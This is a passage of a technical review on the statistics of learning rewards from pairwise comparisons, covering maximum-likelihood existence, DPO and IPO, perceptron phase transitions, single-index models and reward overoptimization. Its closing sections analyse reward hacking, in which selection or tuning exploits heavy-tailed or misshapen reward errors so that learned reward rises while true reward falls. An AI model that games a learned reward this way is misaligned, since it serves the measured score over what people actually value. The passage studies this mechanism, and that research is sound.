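Tang and Ye (2020), in *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended the result from the logistic curve to other choice curves, including the cumulative normal curve of Thurstone's model. They also extended it to elliptical features, which generalize Gaussian features by letting the overall length of the feature vector vary more freely. They warn that the formula may fail for some heavy-tailed features, such as log-normal ones.

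Below the threshold, the direction of w is still useful. Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent on such data turns w towards the max-margin direction, while its length grows logarithmically with training time. The student can therefore order new responses about as well as a max-margin student. But the reward gaps grow with w, so their size depends on when training stops. Since doubling w has the same effect on the tuned policy as halving τ, training the reward model for longer weakens the KL penalty.

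### Inflated weights above the threshold

Even with enough comparisons for a finite estimate, the estimate can be inaccurate. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 data points with 800 features at a signal strength of √5, or about 2.24. This gave 5 data points per feature, which is above the threshold of 3.07 and within a common rule of thumb for safe use of the classical formulas. On average, the fitted weights were 1.5 times the true ones (their theory predicts 1.499). The fitted weights for features with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with 2.66 under the classical formula.

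The cause is overfitting. With 800 free weights, the model can fit chance patterns in 4,000 verdicts, so the verdicts look more predictable than they are and the fitted gaps are too large. As α falls towards the threshold, the inflation factor grows without limit, so infinite weights are the extreme case of the same problem. At α = 10 the factor is still 1.168. Simulations with 200, 400 and 800 features gave 1.170, 1.169 and 1.168.

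When the reward is inflated by a factor of 1.5, a reward gap that should give the better response a 73% chance of winning gives it about 82%. Tuning a policy with the inflated reward is like using a τ that is a third too small. The random errors in w turn its direction away from the teacher's. From the theory's two numbers, the overlap is 0.85 at α = 5, which gives a generalization error of 18%. At α = 10, the overlap is 0.93 and the error is 12%.

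The inflation factor depends on the true weights only through the signal strength, so an analyst who can estimate the signal strength can divide out the inflation. Sur and Candès estimate it by discarding data at random until some direction fits all the data that remain, then calculating the signal strength from the sample ratio at that point. A ratio of 3.07, for example, corresponds to a signal strength of about 2.24. Their predictions also held for features that, before rescaling, took only the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic markers do.

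### What regularization repairs

A penalty on the squared length of w always produces a finite estimate, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the fit can improve. It also helps the student rank, as the near-optimal results for penalized logistic regression showed. But the strength of the penalty then largely determines the size of the reward gaps, and the strength that gives the best ordering need not give the right gaps.

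A penalty based on the Jeffreys prior needs no tuning. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood, and this term falls without limit as the weights grow. The estimate is finite as long as the features are linearly independent, which requires at least as many comparisons as features. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, tested the penalty in many simulations. Where the ordinary estimate exists, the penalized weights averaged 1.016 times the true ones, so the penalty removed nearly all of the inflation. Where it does not exist, the penalized weights were too small. They are about 36% of their true size when the signal strength is 10 and α is 3.3, according to a formula fitted to the simulations. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz conjecture that dividing the weights by the ratio this formula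 gives recovers the true scale on average, but nobody has proved it.

### DPO when every verdict goes one way

In DPO, the same problem affects the policy itself. If A wins every recorded comparison with B, the best-fitting probability that A wins is 1. The logistic function in DPO's formula reaches 1 only when the gap between the two responses' log-ratios is infinite, so the tuned policy must give B a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ.

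Suppose the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer to the question about the South African president a probability of 40%. If 99% of judges prefer that answer, DPO at τ = 10 raises its probability only to 51%, because the KL penalty is very strong. If all of them prefer it, DPO raises the probability to 100%, whatever the value of τ. Most preference data contain only one verdict per pair, so nearly every pair looks unanimous. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) explains that the Bradley-Terry reward is then undefined, and that DPO ignores the KL penalty and overfits the preference data.

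Whether this happens across a whole dataset depends on how flexible the policy is. If the log-ratios were linear in a fixed set of features, DPO would be ordinary logistic regression and the Candès-Sur threshold would apply. Enough contradictory verdicts on similar pairs would then keep the log-ratios finite. A language model with far more parameters than comparisons can probably fit them all, and in practice stopping training limits the drift.

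Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023, identity preference optimization (IPO). As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, DPO in effect maximizes the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. IPO maximizes the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, minus the same KL penalty. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the motive as reducing the overfitting of methods that rely on a Bradley-Terry model. For each pair the IPO loss is

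(difference of log-ratios − 1/(2τ))²,

so a unanimous verdict asks for a finite change. In the example, IPO moves the Ramaphosa answer from 40% to 52% at τ = 1 and to 83% at τ = 0.25.

The survey also reports a synthetic bandit experiment, with a handful of possible responses, in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid doing so. But in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), language models tuned with either method on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness lost much of their performance on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics. The paper attributes this to a failure of KL regularization in both methods. Infinite rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because IPO's target is finite. Both losses are computed only on responses in the dataset, and leave the policy's behaviour on unrelated prompts unconstrained.

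### A sudden jump to perfect generalization

None of this involves a jump in how well a student ranks. The classic example of such a jump has a noiseless teacher whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that every feature counts equally, either for or against a response. The student is restricted to the same kind of weights. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the threshold as α ≈ 1.245. Below it, exponentially many binary vectors agree with all the comparisons, and above it only the teacher does. With 4,096 features, about 5,100 comparisons bring the error to zero, while the best student with continuous weights needs 180,000 to reach an error of 1%.

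A rough count explains the jump. Consider all binary vectors that differ from the teacher in a share δ of their weights. There are about exp(d·H(δ)) of them, where H(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). Their overlap with the teacher is 1 − 2δ, so each disagrees with a new comparison with probability ε = arccos(1 − 2δ)/π. After αd comparisons the expected number of survivors is

exp(d·[H(δ) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

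The bracket is always negative close to the teacher. Even a vector with only one of its 4,096 weights wrong contradicts about 50 of the 5,100 comparisons, so vectors this close are ruled out early. Farther away, there are so many candidates that some remain consistent with the comparisons for longer. The last ones to be ruled out have about 15% of their weights wrong and misjudge a quarter of new comparisons. After that, only the teacher remains, so the error drops from a quarter directly to zero.

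This count puts the transition at α = 1.448, which is too high because a few unusual datasets with very many survivors dominate the average. The replica method counts survivors in a typical dataset and gives the lower figure. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the replica formula correct and put the jump at about 1.249. No method could achieve perfect generalization below α = 1, since each weight holds one bit and each comparison supplies at most one. Physicists call the jump a first-order transition, like the freezing of water. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) describes two competing solutions, one with poor generalization and one with perfect generalization, and the second becomes dominant at the threshold.

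The learning curve jumps because the weights are discrete. With continuous weights, there is always another candidate slightly closer to the teacher, so the comparisons rule out candidates gradually, starting with those farthest from the teacher, and the learning curve is smooth. Having many irrelevant features does not by itself produce a jump. When Barbier and colleagues set some of the teacher's weights to zero and drew the rest from a Gaussian, the best possible error still fell smoothly.

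A sharp threshold also requires a student that uses the discreteness of the teacher's weights. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared length treats all directions alike, and so do Gaussian features of equal variance. Its learning curve is therefore the same for a binary teacher as for any other teacher of the same length, with no jump. Noise also rules out perfect learning. Changing one weight alters each Bradley-Terry probability by order 1/√d, so αd comparisons provide only a finite amount of evidence about that weight, however large d is, and some share of the weights stays wrong. Language models have continuous weights and learn from noisy judgements, so the abrupt gains that researchers report in them probably need a different explanation.

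### Enough data but no fast algorithm

Above α = 1.249 the comparisons identify the binary teacher, but a student still has to find it among 2^4,096 candidates. The message-passing algorithm of Barbier and colleagues finds it only above α ≈ 1.493, or about 6,100 comparisons for 4,096 features. According to state evolution, the overlap starts near zero, rises with each pass and stops at the first value that another pass would leave unchanged. Below α ≈ 1.493 that value is poor, so the algorithm never reaches the perfect solution. Theorists call the interval between the two ratios a hard phase.

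Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that does better in this interval and were inclined to think that none exists. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four other algorithms that also succeed only outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5. Below the window, they find a vector that fits but is not the teacher. The evidence is that the algorithms tried so far have failed, which is weaker than a proof. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) still treats the mathematical description of hard regions as a fundamental open question.

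One proposed explanation is that typical solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated, meaning that a student would have to change a sizeable share of its weights to get from one to any other solution. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) points out that this alone does not make the problem hard, because an algorithm does not have to find a typical solution. For example, when the verdicts are random and there is no teacher, solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.833 and nearly all of them appear to be isolated, yet fast algorithms provably find solutions up to α = 0.1. These algorithms seem to find solutions in rare, dense clusters.

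In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied stable algorithms, whose output barely changes when the data are slightly perturbed. They proved that no stable algorithm can find an isolated solution with probability above about 84%, and that those that almost always find some solution almost never find an isolated one. A binary teacher is an isolated solution, so the theorem suggests why students fail to find it. It does not prove this, because it covers only random verdicts, and a teacher's verdicts contain information about where the teacher is.

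The other main tool is the overlap gap property. It holds when any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different. As the data change gradually, a stable algorithm's output also changes gradually, so to move from one group of near-optimal solutions to another, it would have to pass through a region that contains none. Theorists have used this argument to rule out broad classes of algorithms in several models.

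When a student is trained by gradient descent on a non-convex loss, it is more useful to predict the error that a fast algorithm can reach than the lowest possible error, which may be much lower. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, calculate such reachable errors for models that include small two-layer networks on Gaussian data. They construct a message-passing algorithm and derive its training and test error exactly. They expect that no polynomial-time method can fit the training data better, but have not proved this. In one example, where the student's activation function differed from the teacher's, projected gradient descent came close to the predicted errors. A message-passing algorithm that was given the teacher's true form had a much lower test error, so part of the student's error came from assuming the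 wrong form and would remain even with more computing time.

### Ranking items that have no features

Sometimes a judge compares a fixed set of items, such as chess players or language models, and each item has its own score with no features linking it to the others. This is still logistic regression, with d equal to the number of items, but each comparison involves only two of the d weights, which makes the existence threshold very different.

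Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 found the exact condition for finite scores. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from any item to any other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the scores are finite and equal. If A has never lost, raising its score always improves the fit, so its score goes to infinity. The same happens to a group of items that has never lost to an outsider.

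A short calculation gives the number of comparisons this takes. With coin-flip verdicts on n random pairs among d items, each item loses n/d times on average, and the chance that it never loses is about e^(−n/d). The expected number of undefeated items, d·e^(−n/d), falls below one at n = d ln d. For 4,096 items that is about 34,000 comparisons, roughly four times as many as for 4,096 Gaussian features. Because ln d keeps growing, no fixed sample ratio n/d is enough in the proportional limit. This happens because the comparisons are sparse. A Gaussian comparison gives some information about every weight, but here the results between other items do not help with an item that has never lost.

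Real differences in quality make the condition harder to meet, since the best items rarely lose. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a sufficient condition that applies to any choice of pairs. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is at least 2 ln d / n, the scores fail to exist with probability at most 2/√d. This eigenvalue is small when few comparisons link one part of the set to the rest, or when the outcomes of those comparisons are nearly certain. If judges compare every pair among 1,000 items once, this sufficient condition allows a reward gap of up to about 4.2 between the best and the worst item.

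Ranking accuracy also changes sharply at certain noise levels. *Phase Transitions in Approximate Ranking* (Gao, 2019) assumes that each item occupies one of d evenly spaced positions and that every pair yields a noisy measurement. The signal-to-noise ratio is dβ²/(4σ²), where β is the spacing between neighbouring positions and σ is the noise in one measurement. Below 1/d², the best possible ranking is about as bad as a guess. Between 1/d² and 1, the mean squared error in rank falls in inverse proportion to the ratio. Above 1 it falls exponentially, and above ln d the ranking is exactly right with high probability. The change at 1 occurs because positions are whole numbers, so once the noise in an item's average result is smaller than the spacing, rounding to the nearest position removes nearly all of the error. When results depend on differences in ability, a fast algorithm achieves these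 rates, so this model has no hard phase.

Single verdicts are far from the exponential regime. Suppose each measurement is one win or loss, scored +1 or −1, and its average changes linearly with the difference in position. The average cannot exceed 1, so β is at most about 1/d and the ratio at most about 1/(4d). For 1,000 items the ratio is at most about 0.00025, so typical errors are some tens of places. Reaching a ratio of 1 would take roughly 4,000 verdicts on every pair. If the true rewards vary continuously instead of being evenly spaced, some neighbours will be nearly tied, and ordering those correctly takes even more verdicts.

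## How a reward network finds the features people value

Every student so far has received its features ready-made and has only had to weight them. A reward network trained end to end must also find out which combinations of its inputs matter. The simplest model of this task is the single-index model, in which the true reward depends on one hidden direction:

r(x) = f(t·x).

Here x is a list of d numbers describing a prompt and response, t is a direction of length 1, and the curve f is the link function. If t·x measures how cautious an answer is, and people like moderate caution best, f rises to a peak and then falls. A linear teacher has f(z) = z. Theorists usually draw x from a standard Gaussian. An unknown f adds difficulties, but finding t usually takes most of the data.

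### The information exponent

How hard t is to find depends on the shape of f, which theorists describe with Hermite polynomials. The first four are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. When z is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages to zero, so f splits into separate parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. The information exponent is the degree of the lowest nonzero part.

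If f(z) = z³ − 3z, then the average of z·f(z) is the average of z⁴ minus three times the average of z², which is 3 − 3 = 0. The degree-2 part is also zero, by symmetry, so the information exponent is 3. A student that fits a linear model to the scores finds no trend, even though the reward depends only on t·x.

The exponent matters because a neuron starts out knowing almost nothing. A random weight vector w of length 1 has an overlap R with t of only about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 features. Suppose the student uses one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small step of size η on each new example and then rescales w to length 1. If the information exponent is k, a step raises R by about ηR^(k−1) on average. The step also adds random movement perpendicular to t, of length about η√d, and the rescaling then shrinks R by about η²dR/2. Growth wins at the start only if η is below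 about d^(−k/2). For k above 2, escaping from the starting region then takes about

d^((k−2)/2) / η = d^(k−1)

steps. For k = 1 or 2 it takes about d, up to logarithms. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues proved this scaling in 2021. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 4,096 features require 17 million examples when k = 3 and 69 billion when k = 4.

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) works out the training curve for an exponent-2 case in which the teacher sums the squares of a few hidden projections. The lengths of the student's weight vectors settle first. Then the error stays on a plateau while each overlap grows exponentially from its tiny initial value. The neurons barely affect each other at this stage, so extra neurons help mainly by raising the chance that one of them happens to start with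 a large overlap. Simulations with 10,000 inputs followed the predicted curves closely.

### The generative exponent

The information exponent limits a particular kind of training, and a student can sometimes get around it by transforming the labels. With f(z) = z³ − 3z, the average of z·f(z) is 0, but the average of z·f(z)³ is 324. A student that cubes every score before looking for a linear trend therefore finds t easily.

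*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For z³ − 3z it is 1. As *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarizes, it is 2 for any even polynomial (one unchanged when z becomes −z) and 1 for any other polynomial, so by this measure polynomial rewards are never very hard to learn, whatever their degree.

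Other rewards are hard for efficient algorithms to learn. The function f(z) = z²·exp(−z²) has a generative exponent of 4, and smooth functions exist with any exponent. Damian and colleagues proved that when the generative exponent k is above 2, two broad classes of efficient algorithm need about d^(k/2) examples, where d is the number of features, and they gave an algorithm that succeeds with that many. Brute-force search needs only a number proportional to d. With a binary teacher, the best known fast algorithm needed about a fifth more comparisons than the minimum, but here the gap grows as a power of d. For 4,096 features and an exponent of 4, it is roughly the difference between thousands of examples and 17 million.

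Some training procedures transform the labels as a side effect, so nobody has to do it by hand. If SGD takes two steps on the same example, the second gradient contains powers of the label. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, showed that the learning rate of the first step determines whether these powers matter. If it is large enough, the number of examples needed depends on the generative exponent, but if it is too small, that number depends on the information exponent again, even though the algorithm is the same.

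### Training the first layer on weighted rewards

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to reward models and examines how the result affects the tuned policy. In the paper's model, x has a standard Gaussian distribution under the reference policy. The student, a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, is trained on scores y = f(t·x) plus bounded noise. The link function f is a polynomial with a maximum, so rewards are bounded above.

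The first stage trains only the directions of the neurons. Each example gets the weight exp(y/τ₁), the same factor as in an exponential tilt, but with its own temperature τ₁. Early in training, the weight has the effect of replacing the label y with

y·exp(y/τ₁) = y + y²/τ₁ + y³/(2τ₁²) + …

The weighted label thus contains every power of the score, including any power that reveals t. Let p be the generative exponent and I the lowest power of f whose information exponent is p. The useful signal then has a strength of about 1/τ₁^(I−1), and the time to find the direction, in steps that each use one new score, is about

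τ₁^(2(I−1)) · d^max(p−1, 1).

After this time, a constant fraction of the neurons have an overlap with t well above chance. Bringing them to an overlap of 1 − ε takes about τ₁^(2(I−1))·d/ε² more steps. The result also requires the neurons' activation function to have a suitable Hermite part.

The reward f(z) = −z⁴ + 6z² − 3 peaks at z = ±√3. Its information exponent is 4, so ordinary one-pass SGD needs about d³ steps. Its generative exponent is 2, and squaring the reward is enough to reveal the direction, so weighted training needs about τ₁²·d steps. The power of d in weighted training is 1 for every reward the theorem covers, because all of them are polynomials.

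The formula favours a low temperature, but the proof works only above a floor, because later terms of the series may cancel the useful one if τ₁ is too small. Higuchi and colleagues interpret the floor as protection against concentrating on a few misleading high-scoring examples before the network has found the right features. The theorem does not show that learning fails below the floor. The floor is a constant, which is new. An earlier analysis needed a temperature that grew with a power of log d, which makes the weights nearly uniform and removes most of the benefit.

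It is unclear how much of this speed-up carries over to practice. The standard Bradley-Terry fit has no exponential weights, and the analysis follows only the leading part of the gradient, an approximation that is accurate while the network's own output is small.

### From the fitted reward to the policy's true reward

In the second stage, Higuchi and colleagues freeze the neurons' directions, give the neurons random thresholds, and fit the output weights to new scores by ridge regression. They weight this regression too, at the temperature τ₂ of the policy that the reward will produce, and τ₂ can be lower than τ₁.

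The second weighting is needed because a low average error on responses from the reference policy does not guarantee a good tuned policy. Suppose 999 of 1,000 responses have a true reward of 0, which the learned reward matches exactly, and the remaining one has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward of 5. The mean squared error is only 0.036. But tilting multiplies the bad response's weight by exp(5/τ), so its share rises from 0.1% to 13% at τ = 1 and to 96% at τ = 0.5. Underestimating its reward by the same amount would have done almost no harm, because the tuned policy would have avoided it. This is the basic mechanism of overoptimization, and it barely affects the error measured on reference data.

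Higuchi and colleagues therefore measure how much true reward the learned policy loses compared with an ideal tilted policy. They split the loss into three parts. One comes from using a different temperature from the ideal policy's. At low temperatures, if the reward has an ordinary rounded peak, it is about half the difference between the two temperatures. Another comes from a technical restriction: the policy may use only responses within a fixed distance of the centre, because a learned polynomial can behave wildly far from the data. The third part comes from errors in the learned reward, and it is at most

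(2MD/τ₂) · (weighted error of the learned reward).

M is the largest absolute true reward within the permitted region. The error is a root mean square under the weighted training distribution, ignoring any constant shift, since that doesn't affect the policy. D measures how poorly this distribution covers the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. If the learned policy gives high probability to responses that are rare in the weighted data, D is large and the guarantee is weak.

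Under this bound, low temperatures require many more scores, because the sampling term falls only as the fourth root of the number of scores. For a rounded peak, halving τ₂ multiplies that term by about 2.6, and offsetting the increase takes about 45 times as many scores, even if D stays the same. This figure applies to the idealized version, which weights examples by their observed scores. A more practical version computes the weights from an earlier, imperfect estimate of the reward, and in its general bound the number of scores needed also grows with the number of independent directions in the first layer. With ten directions, halving τ₂ takes about 16,000 times as many scores. Higuchi and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature closest to the target that still keeps the bound on the learning error tolerable. These results are upper limits with unspecified constants, unlike the exact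 learning curves for linear students, and the number of scores actually needed may be much lower.

### Comparisons instead of scores

This analysis uses noisy scores as labels, which is its main limitation for preference learning. A judge who only says that A is better than B gives no y for exp(y/τ₁), so the first stage as it stands cannot run on comparisons.

No published analysis appears to extend the two exponents to Bradley-Terry comparisons. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares training on scores with training on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Using differences removes any error that depends only on the prompt, but with linear rewards it can increase the variance of the estimate. The targets are still numbers, though, and the linear results assume known features. Cui's review discusses Siamese networks, in which two copies of a network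 share weights and each processes one of a pair of inputs, much as a reward model scores two responses. In 2024 Cui knew of no full solution for these networks in the proportional limit.

One difficulty is that a comparison depends on two projections, t·x for response A and t·x for response B. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) extends the information exponent to several directions with a quantity called leap complexity. This quantity accounts for how networks learn simple terms first and use them to find more complicated ones, but the theory covers only numerical targets and squared loss.

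A comparison's verdict takes only two values, so any transformation of it amounts to a shift and a rescaling. Transforming the verdicts, for example by cubing them, therefore cannot uncover a hidden direction, although the comparison itself has already transformed the scores.

The earlier example reward, f(z) = z³ − 3z, falls as z goes from −1 to 1, where 68% of responses lie, and rises on either side. In the raw scores, a few extreme values exactly cancel the downward trend in the middle. A noiseless comparison records only which score is higher, so extreme values lose their extra influence and no longer cancel the trend. Numerical integration gives an average of −0.24 for the product of A's projection and the verdict (+1 if A wins, −1 if B wins). Hebb's rule, the simplest of the linear students, therefore finds the line along which t lies, using only about six times as many comparisons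 as it would for a linear reward. One-pass SGD on the raw scores would need about d² examples.

This advantage has limits. If the reward is an even function, Hebb's sum is zero on average, so the student has to use squares and products of features. Comparisons also cannot lower the generative exponent. Once B is fixed, the outcome of a comparison is a random function of A's score, and Damian and colleagues proved that no processing of the labels, random or not, can lower the exponent.

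Noise also matters more than it does for a linear reward. Small reward gaps fall where the logistic function is almost straight, so the average verdict is nearly proportional to the gap and the cancellation returns. In the cubic example, halving already small gaps multiplies the number of comparisons that Hebb's rule needs by about 64, compared with 4 for a linear reward. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds a related effect in single-index models generally, where heavy label noise can make a direction much harder for fast algorithms to find, even when the generative exponent is low.

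### Exact solutions for attention layers

Reward models are usually transformers, whose attention layers let each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on the others. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution for a simple version, a single attention layer with Gaussian tokens, in the proportional limit. As the sample ratio grows, the best fit switches abruptly from attending to tokens by position to attending by meaning. The student sees the teacher's full output for every sentence, which is far more information than the result of a comparison.

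That model has few trainable directions and uses the same weights for queries and keys, the two projections that determine which tokens attend to which. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) finds sharp data thresholds for stacks of such layers. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) allows full-width query and key matrices and shows that gradient descent can reach the lowest possible error. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) calculates the training and test error of a single trained layer and the singular values of its weights, whose pattern qualitatively resembles that in more realistic transformers. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) extends the approach to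 attention-only networks with several layers and heads, and shows that their average loss on new data depends on only a fixed, finite set of quantities.

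## What exact models say about optimizing a learned reward

Developers fit a reward in order to optimize it. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the learned reward and keeps the highest-scoring one. (Here n is the number of responses, not the number of comparisons.) For Gaussian features and linear rewards, a short calculation gives the effect on the true reward, which never falls. Overoptimization requires more complicated models, many of which assume its cause rather than deriving it.

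### Best-of-n with a linear reward

Measure the features of responses from their average, and scale them so that φ has d independent standard Gaussian components. Give t and w length 1, so that the true reward t·φ and the learned reward w·φ both have a standard deviation of 1. The true reward then splits into two parts,

t·φ = R(w·φ) + √(1 − R²)·z,

where R is the overlap and z is a standard Gaussian that is independent of the learned reward. Best-of-n looks only at w·φ. It raises w·φ from 0 to e_n, the expected maximum of n standard normals, and leaves the average of z at zero. The expected gain in true reward is therefore R·e_n.

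The KL cost depends only on ranks. The winner's learned reward lies below the quantile u only if all n responses lie below it, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's quantile thus has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, whereas a random response's quantile has density 1. Averaging the logarithm of the winner's density gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | e_n | KL | Gain in true reward, R = 0.93 | Gain in true reward, R = 0.5 |
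| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.01 | 1.62 |

In an earlier example, unpenalized logistic regression reached an overlap of 0.93 with ten comparisons per feature. Even at an overlap of 0.5, where the student misorders a third of new pairs, best-of-100 gains 1.25 standard deviations of true reward on average. About 8% of the responses it selects are worse than the average response.

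The improvement in learned reward exceeds the improvement in true reward by (1 − R)·e_n, and this gap keeps growing with n. But as long as R is positive, the true reward keeps growing too, so there is no peak for more comparisons to postpone. More comparisons raise R, which makes the true reward curve steeper.

Tuning the policy with a KL penalty gives a similar result. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(w·φ/τ) shifts its mean by w/τ and leaves its covariance unchanged. The true reward rises by R/τ and the KL divergence is 1/(2τ²), so the gain is R·√(2·KL). At the same KL, best-of-10 achieves 92% of this gain and best-of-100 93%.

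A more general formula shows why nothing goes wrong here. Differentiating the exponential tilt with respect to 1/τ gives

rate of change of the average true reward = covariance of the true and learned rewards,

where the covariance runs over the responses that the tuned policy currently produces. So the true reward starts to fall when, among those responses, a higher learned reward goes with a lower true reward. In the linear Gaussian model the covariance is R at every τ, however far the policy has moved.

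### What it takes for the true reward to fall

One way to break the model is to change the candidates. Suppose the student learned from features with equal variance in every direction, but the responses it now has to choose between have covariance Σ. Best-of-n then changes the true reward by

e_n · (t·Σw)/√(w·Σw),

which can be negative even if R is positive. Take a teacher that values caution and dislikes length, with weights 0.8 and −0.6, and a student that has the sign of length wrong, with weights 0.8 and 0.6. The overlap is 0.28. If the length of the candidates has twice the standard deviation it had in training, then t·Σw = 0.64 − 4 × 0.36 = −0.80, and selection lowers the true reward.

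t·Σw can be negative only if the candidates' variance in some direction is more than (1 + R)/(1 − R) times their variance in another, because t·Σw is a quarter of the difference between (t + w)·Σ(t + w) and (t − w)·Σ(t − w). That ratio is 1.8 for an overlap of 0.28, 3 for 0.5 and about 28 for 0.93, so with an accurate reward the candidates can change a lot before t·Σw becomes negative. However, the formula is still a constant multiplied by e_n, so the true reward either rises for every n or falls for every n. A change of covariance alone can't produce the rise and later fall that researchers have measured in language models.

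If the true reward is nonlinear, optimizing a learned linear reward too hard can lower the true reward. Let s be the caution of an answer in standard deviations, and let the true reward be s − s²/4, which peaks at s = 2. A noiseless teacher prefers the more cautious answer of a pair unless the two values of s add up to more than 4, which happens in about one random pair in 430. A linear student will therefore learn that more caution is better, and will be right on 99.8% of new comparisons. But best-of-n then selects the most cautious of n responses, and a large n pushes s past the peak. The average true reward is −0.25 for a single response, 0.86 for best-of-10, 0.89 for best-of-100 and 0.58 for best-of-1,000, and it is highest when n is between 30 and 40. The student has learned the right direction but the wrong shape for the reward, and ordinary comparisons contain very little information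 about that shape.

Errors with heavy tails also produce a decline. Let the learned reward equal the true reward, a standard Gaussian, for 99 responses in 100. For the remaining one, add an overestimate drawn from a distribution so heavy-tailed that the largest overestimate always decides the winner. If none of the n responses has such an error, selection works perfectly. If any has one, the winner's true reward is no better than average. The expected gain is

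0.99ⁿ · e_n,

which peaks at about 1.53 with 23 responses, drops to 0.92 with 100 and is practically zero with 1,000. The true reward ends up back at its starting level, not below it, because the errors have nothing to do with quality.

With Gaussian errors this does not happen, because very high learned rewards still come partly from high true rewards. With heavy tails they come almost entirely from errors, and a KL penalty offers little protection. Suppose the chance of an error larger than M is 1/M². A policy can move 0.1% of its probability to responses with errors above a million. This raises the average learned reward by at least 1,000 and the KL by only about 0.02, and it hardly affects the true reward. As M increases, the gain in learned reward grows faster than the KL, so the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf,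 Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) credits Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso with showing in 2024 that RLHF can fail under heavy-tailed errors despite its KL penalty.

In all these examples, the analyst chose the flaw. The calculation gives the peak's location and height, but it does not show that a reward network trained on comparisons would have that kind of flaw.

### A judge with the wrong favourite answer

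Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve a model in which an error in the judge leads to a decline. The teacher answers a question x with a number that is a linear function of x. The student performs Bayesian linear regression on noisy examples of the teacher's answers, which gives it a Gaussian distribution of answers to each new question, with standard deviation s. It draws n answers from this distribution. A judge scores each one by minus its squared distance from the answer given by the judge's own linear rule, and the student returns one with probability proportional to exp(score/T). At T = 0 this is best-of-n. In the proportional limit, Halder and Pehlevan derive the mean and variance of the student's answers in closed form and use them to obtain the error of the returned answer.

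A perfect judge picks the drawn answer that is closest to the truth. For large n, about 2nεp of the answers fall within a small distance ε of the truth, where p is the density of the student's answers there. The distance to the closest answer is then exponentially distributed with mean 1/(2np), and its mean square is 1/(2n²p²). Inserting the Gaussian density gives

error = (π s²/n²) · exp(Δ²/s²),

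where Δ is the distance between the student's average answer and the truth. So ten times as many draws reduce the error a hundredfold, regardless of how much training data the student had. If the student's average is off by two standard deviations, a single draw has an expected squared error of 5s², and best-of-100 reduces it to about 0.017s².

With an imperfect judge, the error approaches the judge's own error as the number of draws n grows, because some answer will lie arbitrarily close to the one the judge scores highest. Suppose the student's answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the truth is 1, and the judge scores an answer of 3 highest. With one draw, the expected squared error is 2. With more draws, the selected answer moves towards 3 and passes the truth. The error falls to 0.47 with five draws, rises to about 2.4 with 100, and approaches 4.

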